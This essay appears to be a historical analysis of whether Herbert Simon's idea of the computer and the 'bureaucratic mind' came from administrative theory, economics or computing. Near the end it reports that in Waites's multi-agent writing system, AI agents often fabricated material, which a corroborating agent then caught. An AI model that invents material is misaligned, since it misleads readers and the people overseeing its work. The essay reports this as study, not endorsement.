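However, the paper compares the program's hierarchies not with a city department but with those that psychologists had found in people, especially chess players. The authors also insist that they are not using the computer as a "crude analogy" to human behaviour, since the same program can describe both a machine and a person. This puts the computer and the mind in one class, but not the organization. Simon connected organizations with the other two in later recollections, including a letter to Gigerenzer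 and Goldstein in which he said that studying organizations had prepared him and Newell to see the computer as they did.

The comparison between organizations and programs fails most clearly where people have interests of their own. Subroutines have no careers or loyalties, and they cannot refuse an order as an employee can. The Logic Theorist has no counterpart to the quarrel over Milwaukee's playgrounds, because its chaining method has no budget to lose when the executive routine tries detachment first.

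Control can still fail in a program, even without disloyal subordinates. According to Simon, the General Problem Solver tended to descend into one subgoal after another, and its top levels had no way to take back control. In an office, a manager could telephone and ask what was taking so long. The program needed another method, and from the mid-1960s researchers found one in production systems, which consist of rules that apply when their conditions are met.

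In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill identify a deeper difference between *Administrative Behavior* and Newell and Simon's work on problem solving. They observe that in *Administrative Behavior*, people with limited abilities make good enough decisions because the organization around them makes up for those limits. In the work on problem solving, the environment shrinks to the series of choices that a problem presents, which Agre and Horswill argue blurs the line between the agent and its environment. They accept this approach for logic and chess, where a solver can simulate the whole task internally, but think the distinction between agent and environment is crucial when actions have uncertain results.

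This criticism affects the phrase "bureaucratic mind." In Simon's administrative theory, the bureaucracy surrounds the person and supplies what the person lacks, whereas in the Logic Theorist, the hierarchy and fixed procedures are inside the problem solver. Treating the mind as a bureaucracy therefore changes the bureaucracy's role from an aid for a limited thinker to an explanation of how that thinker works.

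### Hierarchy without a boss

By 1962 Simon was applying the idea of hierarchy far beyond offices and programs. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) defined a hierarchy as a system made of subsystems, each with subsystems of its own, down to some lowest level. The word usually implied a boss and subordinates, but he dropped that requirement, remarking that even in human organizations the formal hierarchy "exists only on paper." His examples include business firms, living tissue, atoms and books.

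Administration still shaped Simon's vocabulary. Managers use "span of control" for the number of subordinates who report to one boss, and Simon adapted the phrase, using "span" for the number of subsystems into which any system divides. He had discussed the same quantity in his 1946 article. He signed the later article as Professor of Administration and thanked one foundation for supporting his research on organizations and another for supporting his work on thinking.

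Simon explained why hierarchy is so common with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if the phone rings, the unfinished watch falls apart. Hora puts ten parts together into a stable unit, ten of those units into a larger one, and ten of the larger units into a watch, which makes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies. Simon supposed that each time either man adds a part, he has a one in 100 chance of being interrupted.

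| | Tempus | Hora |
|---|---|---|
| Assemblies per watch | 1 | 111 |
| Pieces in each assembly | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of finishing an assembly uninterrupted | 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 44 in a million | 0.99¹⁰, about 9 in 10 |
| Pieces lost per interruption | about 100 | about 5 |

Tempus loses 20 times as much work per interruption and needs about 20,000 times as many attempts to finish an assembly, but Hora has 111 times as many assemblies to finish. Simon multiplied these ratios, (1/111) × 20 × 20,000, and concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long.

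That figure is about twice the correct one, because the shortcut counts five pieces of work for each of Hora's attempts, although his successful attempts take ten. Including failed attempts, Hora has to add about 1,170 pieces to finish a watch and Tempus about 2.3 million, nearly 2,000 times as many. At ten seconds a piece, Hora finishes in a little over three hours, while Tempus has to work day and night for almost nine months.

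Hora's advantage also depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With a one in 1,000 chance of interruption, Tempus takes only about 50 percent longer than Hora. With no interruptions, Tempus would finish first, because Hora also has to join his units together. Simon used the story to argue that complex organisms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, and he warned readers not to take the numbers seriously.

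Simon's argument explains why organisms and organizations would have similar structures, as Heyck's thesis requires. But the parts of Hora's watch don't give orders or follow procedures, so a system can be hierarchical in Simon's 1962 sense without being a bureaucracy.

Simon also used hierarchy to explain how someone can understand a complex system one piece at a time. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly inside subsystems and only weakly between them. Agre and Horswill mention Simon's model of such a system, a building whose walls limit how much activity in one room affects another. For example, a building that loses no heat might have two equal rooms separated by a thick wall, each divided in half by a thin partition. The halves of the first room start at 26 and 18 degrees, and those of the second at 14 and 10. Heat soon passes through the partitions, bringing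 the first room to about 22 degrees and the second to about 12. Much later, both reach 17. Someone predicting temperatures in one room can therefore nearly ignore the other room for the first hour, and needs only the other room's average temperature for the following days.

The recreation department described earlier works similarly. The head needs to know that a play leader costs $500 but not how the personnel office arrived at that figure. In *The architecture of complexity*, an introduction to a reprint of the article, Cilliers suggests that complex systems may be better understood as both decomposable and non-decomposable. Milwaukee's playgrounds fit that description because maintenance crews and play leaders could work separately day to day, but every extra dollar for one group had to come from the other.

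## Other explanations and later uses of the idea, 1996–2026

Twelve years before Heyck's article, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein explained the same step differently. In "Mind as Computer" (1996), they argued that Simon got his picture of the mind from the computer, a tool he had recently learned to use. They returned to the subject in 2024, quoting letters and emails in which Simon had commented on their argument.

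They think new tools often suggest new theories. Scientists who use a tool every day start to describe their subject in its terms, and colleagues accept the description once they use the tool too. Their comparison case is statistics. Hardly any psychologists described perception or judgement as statistical inference until they had learned to test their own results that way, and such theories caught on only after the methods became standard, around 1955. One of them, signal detection theory, uses the mathematics of a statistical test to describe how a person listening for a faint sound balances false alarms against misses.

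The dates fit Simon's case, since he began to think of people as symbol manipulators soon after learning to program. Better evidence comes from EPAM, a later program that modelled how people perceive and memorize. Simon wrote in 1979 that because computers take time and work serially, it was "natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings." He therefore built EPAM so that the amount it learned would be roughly proportional to time. Seriality, a feature of the machine, thus became part of a theory of the mind. An office is an unlikely source for this idea, because people in an office work at the same time. But the house seller in Simon's 1955 paper already considered offers one by one, so the computer may have strengthened an assumption he had already made.

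Psychologists took much longer to accept the idea, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein attribute to their lack of experience with computers. At Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies in 1965–66, debugging and maintenance took up 56 of the 83 hours the computer was used in an average week. As late as 1969 the center was running no simulations of thinking. Simon found this explanation convincing. He estimated that the number of information-processing psychologists at Carnegie Mellon had probably doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979. But Apple's first computers went on sale only in 1976 and 1977, so personal computers can explain only part of that growth. Heyck's thesis doesn't depend on why others accepted the idea, because it concerns how Simon formed it.

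### Simon's replies

Simon liked the argument, although his own work on scientific discovery had emphasized data. His BACON programs searched measurements for constant ratios and differences, and rediscovered laws such as Kepler's. In a September 1994 email commenting on a draft, he called the emphasis on tools a valuable antidote to the belief that science begins with inspired theories. He agreed that the computer was "the crucial new thing that enabled the cognitive revolution."

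He also thought the case too one-sided. He wrote that only people who were already wondering how to describe humans as information processors could have imagined using the computer this way. People had been wondering about this, he said, in the organization studies at Carnegie Tech and in RAND's study of the early-warning station. He expected that without those studies, he and Newell would have missed the possibility, just as the engineers and mathematicians did.

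Heyck's thesis depends on this order of events. Simon and Newell first studied how people in organizations handle information, then used the computer to turn the idea into a running program. Simon wrote the email fourteen years before Heyck's article appeared, so he can't have been repeating Heyck's interpretation.

This is still Simon's memory of events forty years earlier. By 1994 "information processing" was the name of his school of psychology, and he may have read the phrase back into studies that he would have described differently in 1952. In the same email he insisted that his work with Newell had extended earlier psychology, while Gigerenzer and Goldstein see a sharp break. Someone who saw such continuity in his field might well remember his own career as more continuous than it was. Letters and drafts from 1952 to 1954 would be much better evidence.

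The email also contains a counterexample to its claim. Simon acknowledged that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two other founders of AI, had independently thought of using computers to model symbolic processes, and they had not come from the study of organizations. He argued that they had relied on formal logic and missed heuristic search. But Gigerenzer and Goldstein trace Newell's interest in heuristics to the mathematician George Pólya, who had taught him. Studying organizations was therefore one route to this use of the computer, and even Newell and Simon's program owed something to mathematics.

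Simon objected more firmly to the word "metaphor", which was in the 1996 article's subtitle. In a letter of March 1996 he wrote that he regarded programs that simulate human thought as psychological theories, as entitled to be called theories as the differential equations of physics. This fits Heyck's phrase "species of the genus information processor", because one species in a genus is not a metaphor for another. But Simon's claim is weaker than Heyck's phrase. Just as equations can describe a planet's orbit without being a planet, a program could be a good theory of thinking without doing any thinking.

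Newell and Simon had gone further in 1958, when they announced that there were now machines that think, learn and create. The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to use those words without careful definition. Newell and Simon answered that they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to humans. Their answer puts machines and minds in one class, though the exchange doesn't address organizations.

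### From Prony's table-makers to the computer

Bureaucracy could also have entered Simon's theory of the mind through the computer. Gigerenzer and Goldstein trace the computer back to a project of the French Revolution in which the engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to calculate new logarithmic and trigonometric tables to as many as 25 decimal places. Prony took the idea of dividing the labour from the economist Adam Smith. A few leading mathematicians devised the formulas, seven or eight people trained in analysis worked below them, and 70 or 80 unskilled workers did millions of additions and subtractions.

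A table of squares shows how people who can only add could do such work. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and each difference is 2 more than the last. Once a mathematician has noticed this, a clerk who doesn't know what a square is can add 2 to 7 to get 9, then add 9 to 16 to get 25, and continue this way to the end of the table.

Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, wanted to replace such workers with machinery and cited Prony's methods as his inspiration. Gigerenzer and Goldstein conclude that the machine computer was modelled on the human one, and that Simon later reversed the comparison by modelling people on computer programs. If so, he could have arrived at a "bureaucratic mind" without studying a city government, because the computer was itself modelled on office work.

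The chain is weakest between Babbage and the 1950s. Gigerenzer and Goldstein go from his mechanical computers to the Logic Theorist without showing that the engineers who designed electronic computers copied Prony's hierarchy. Also, the Logic Theorist's levels were in the program that Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote, not in the circuits of the machine that ran it.

Simon's reply is evidence that he did not consciously take Prony as a model. He already knew the story of the computer's debt to Smith, and enjoyed using it to deflate physicists who looked down on economics. But he had never noticed the parallel between Prony's workers and the family and students who acted out his program in 1956, and he was "delighted by the thought." Prony's unskilled workers also made no decisions, whereas Simon had studied offices because people at every level of them do.

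### Office work, economics and bounded rationality

Andrew Mamo's Berkeley history dissertation, *Post-Industrial Engineering* (2011), comes closest to Heyck's position. Mamo argues that AI grew out of studies of mental work, as researchers tried to automate routine decisions in large organizations. He thinks the idea of the computer as a general information processor came from industrial management, and mainly credits technically oriented management schools, such as those at Carnegie Tech and MIT. In his view, neither scientific calculation nor military work would have led directly to this idea.

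Mamo starts with the offices of the late nineteenth century. The US Census Office used Herman Hollerith's punched-card machines for the 1890 census because clerks had been overwhelmed by the previous one. In 1917 William Leffingwell published a manual of office management with step-by-step instructions for opening envelopes and sharpening pencils. This background makes it less surprising that someone would describe mental work as a set of procedures. Unlike Leffingwell, Simon was much more interested in what a clerk takes for granted when making a decision than in how the clerk holds a pencil.

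Simon's own career fits only part of Mamo's account. Carnegie's business school was important to his career, but so was RAND's study of an Air Force early-warning station. Automating office decisions is also an odd description of a program that proved theorems in logic. Simon wrote in his autobiography that he and Newell wanted to simulate human problem solving, not simply to show that computers could solve hard problems. Mamo's explanation fits Simon's 1952 paper on production control better, because that paper concerned rules a factory could follow.

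Jon Agar's *The Government Machine* (2003), a history of the civil service and the computer in Britain, is one of the two books Mamo names as his main influences. It appeared five years before Heyck's article and addresses the broader question of how government and computing developed together. Even if British administration shaped the computer, that would not explain Simon's definition, because Simon learned about administration from American cities and Barnard's book.

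In *Simon and the Sirens*, a 2015 commentary in the journal *Isis*, the historian Lorraine Daston looks to economics instead, arguing that bounded rationality still reflects its origins there. It involves finding an efficient way to reach a goal with as few resources as possible, and leaves little room for deliberation. She also thinks it often imposes limits on reasoning as well as admitting them, and compares this to putting on a blindfold rather than having bad eyesight. In her account, subroutines began as an extension of the division of labour and the loss of skill that came with it.

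Daston is right that Simon's theory economizes on search. His satisficer stops searching early, and the Logic Theorist tried only theorems that looked similar enough to its goal. But the division of labour doesn't show whether he got this idea from economics or administration, since both fields study it. The Milwaukee playgrounds favour administration, because there he was arguing against economic theory and trying to explain how managers behaved. The blindfold is also a poor description of the office as Simon saw it, where procedures and specialists make up for what each person cannot know or work out.

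Stefano Fiori (2011) reverses the direction of influence, arguing in *Forms of Bounded Rationality* that AI gave the concept of bounded rationality its mature form. In that form, developed in the mid-1950s as Simon was beginning to work on AI, rationality is limited because both people and computers can process only so much information.

The timing supports Fiori only in part. Simon drafted his 1955 paper before he learned to program, so the Logic Theorist can't have shaped it, but computing may have influenced it, since he had earlier sketched a chess program. Fiori's account is more convincing for Simon's later work. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Simon described organizations as responding to a stimulus either with an established routine or, if the situation is new, with a search for a solution. A programmer could describe a program in much the same way. By then ideas may well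 have been moving from computers to organizations too, which makes it harder to identify Simon's original source from anything he wrote after 1955.

Fiori also quotes a passage that is awkward for Heyck. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon put the computer and the human mind and brain in a family he called physical symbol systems, which are physical things that store and manipulate symbols. The passage as Fiori quotes it doesn't include organizations, the third member of Heyck's group. Simon had not forgotten social institutions, though, since he called economics one of the sciences of the artificial.

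Later researchers used Simon's idea of bounded rationality without his work on AI. Fiori shows that March came to stress how unclear people's preferences are, while the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter stressed skills that people cannot put into words. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied the systematic errors that rules of thumb produce, and Gigerenzer studied the cases where such rules are more accurate than complicated methods. Evidently, people can believe that human reason is limited without believing that a mind is the same kind of thing as a computer or an office.

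Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Mamo, Daston and Fiori all cite Heyck's biography of Simon. Mamo also cites Heyck's 2006 article on the patrons of behavioural science, and uses his label "liberal managerialist" for the Chicago political scientists who tried to combine expert management with democracy. Fiori's article and Gigerenzer and Goldstein's 2024 chapter do not cite "Defining the Computer", so neither is a reply to it, although their questions are close to Heyck's.

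In his survey of the history of computing, Mamo distinguishes technical histories of machines from histories of the armies, companies and governments that paid for and used them. He suggests that biographies became prominent because they can combine the two on a manageable scale, and he lists Heyck's book among them. The 2008 article similarly uses Simon's definition of the computer to connect the history of programs with the history of administration.

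### Comparing AI with organizations today

People can compare AI systems with bureaucracies without knowing about Simon, and some did so early on. In *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, Petter Holme and Milena Tsvetkova quote two researchers who in 1966 explained the computer to anthropologists as "a clerk with several virtues" that was no better than its instructions. The comparison was a convenient way to describe an unfamiliar machine. A comparison with office work is therefore not enough to show that Simon's theory of administration shaped someone's view of the computer.

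Holme and Tsvetkova don't cite Heyck, but they describe a project that brought Newell's programs back to the study of organizations. In 1992 Kathleen Carley, Newell and colleagues used Soar, Newell's program for general problem solving, to simulate workers who had to find items in a warehouse and fill orders together. The simulated workers could remember, divide up tasks and talk to one another, but to work well together they still needed a model of the other workers and of their organization.

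Holme and Tsvetkova distinguish Simon's approach to AI, which reproduced reasoning as operations on symbols, from connectionism, which builds networks of simple model neurons that learn from examples. Today's language models come mostly from connectionism. Heyck could therefore be completely right about Simon without having explained how these models work. We also could not infer what Simon was thinking in 1955 from a close resemblance between a language model and a government office.

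A language model loosely resembles a census office. The office reduces millions of households to a few categories, and the model reduces an enormous amount of writing to statistical patterns. Both make it possible to use more information than any person could read, but they lose detail, often about unusual cases. This resemblance is in what the two produce. A language model has nothing that corresponds to the ranks and departments that made Simon's organizations bureaucracies.

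The resemblance is closer when several models work together. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, describes a system that divides the job of writing documents among AI agents. The Composer drafts the text, and the Corroborator checks each factual claim against the sources. The Critic judges the argument without seeing the sources, so it can't excuse an unclear passage by looking up what the writer meant. Waites enforces these limits in software by giving the Critic no way to open the sources, whereas a company can usually only tell its staff not to look at them.

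Waites takes his theory from March and Simon's *Organizations* and from Simon's 1962 essay on complexity, including its watchmaker example and Simon's mistaken estimate of the watchmakers' speeds. He doesn't cite Heyck. He compares the limited amount of text an agent can consider at once to the limits on human attention, and uses the organization to compensate for these limits. The bureaucracy is therefore outside the thinker, as in *Administrative Behavior*, which differs from the "bureaucratic mind" of Heyck's title.

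Waites's agents are also less trustworthy than the officials in Simon's idealized office. Simon's playground supervisor can accept the budget as a premise without checking it. In Waites's system, the Corroborator judged that 381 of the 733 documents it reviewed (52 percent) contained fabricated material. He therefore needs an organization closer to an audit department than to the cooperative hierarchy Simon described.

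The system completed 69 percent of 474 writing tasks, at an average cost of $0.29 per completed task. Quality scores rose by an average of 79 percent between the first draft and the accepted one. But the Critic gave the scores and the Composer revised in response to the Critic's comments, so the increase is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds. In one case Waites gave the system an impossible task, a literature review based only on raw search transcripts. Over five rounds, the system went from inventing material to refusing and suggesting alternatives. Waites acknowledges that he can't tell whether the division of roles caused this change, since the agents had also been exposed to ideas about refusal.

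All the agents were Claude 4.5 models, and the system wrote much of the paper about itself under Waites's direction. He proposes two comparisons that would test the design properly. One would give the whole job to a single agent. The other would keep the separate roles but let the Critic open the sources, with an instruction to ignore them.
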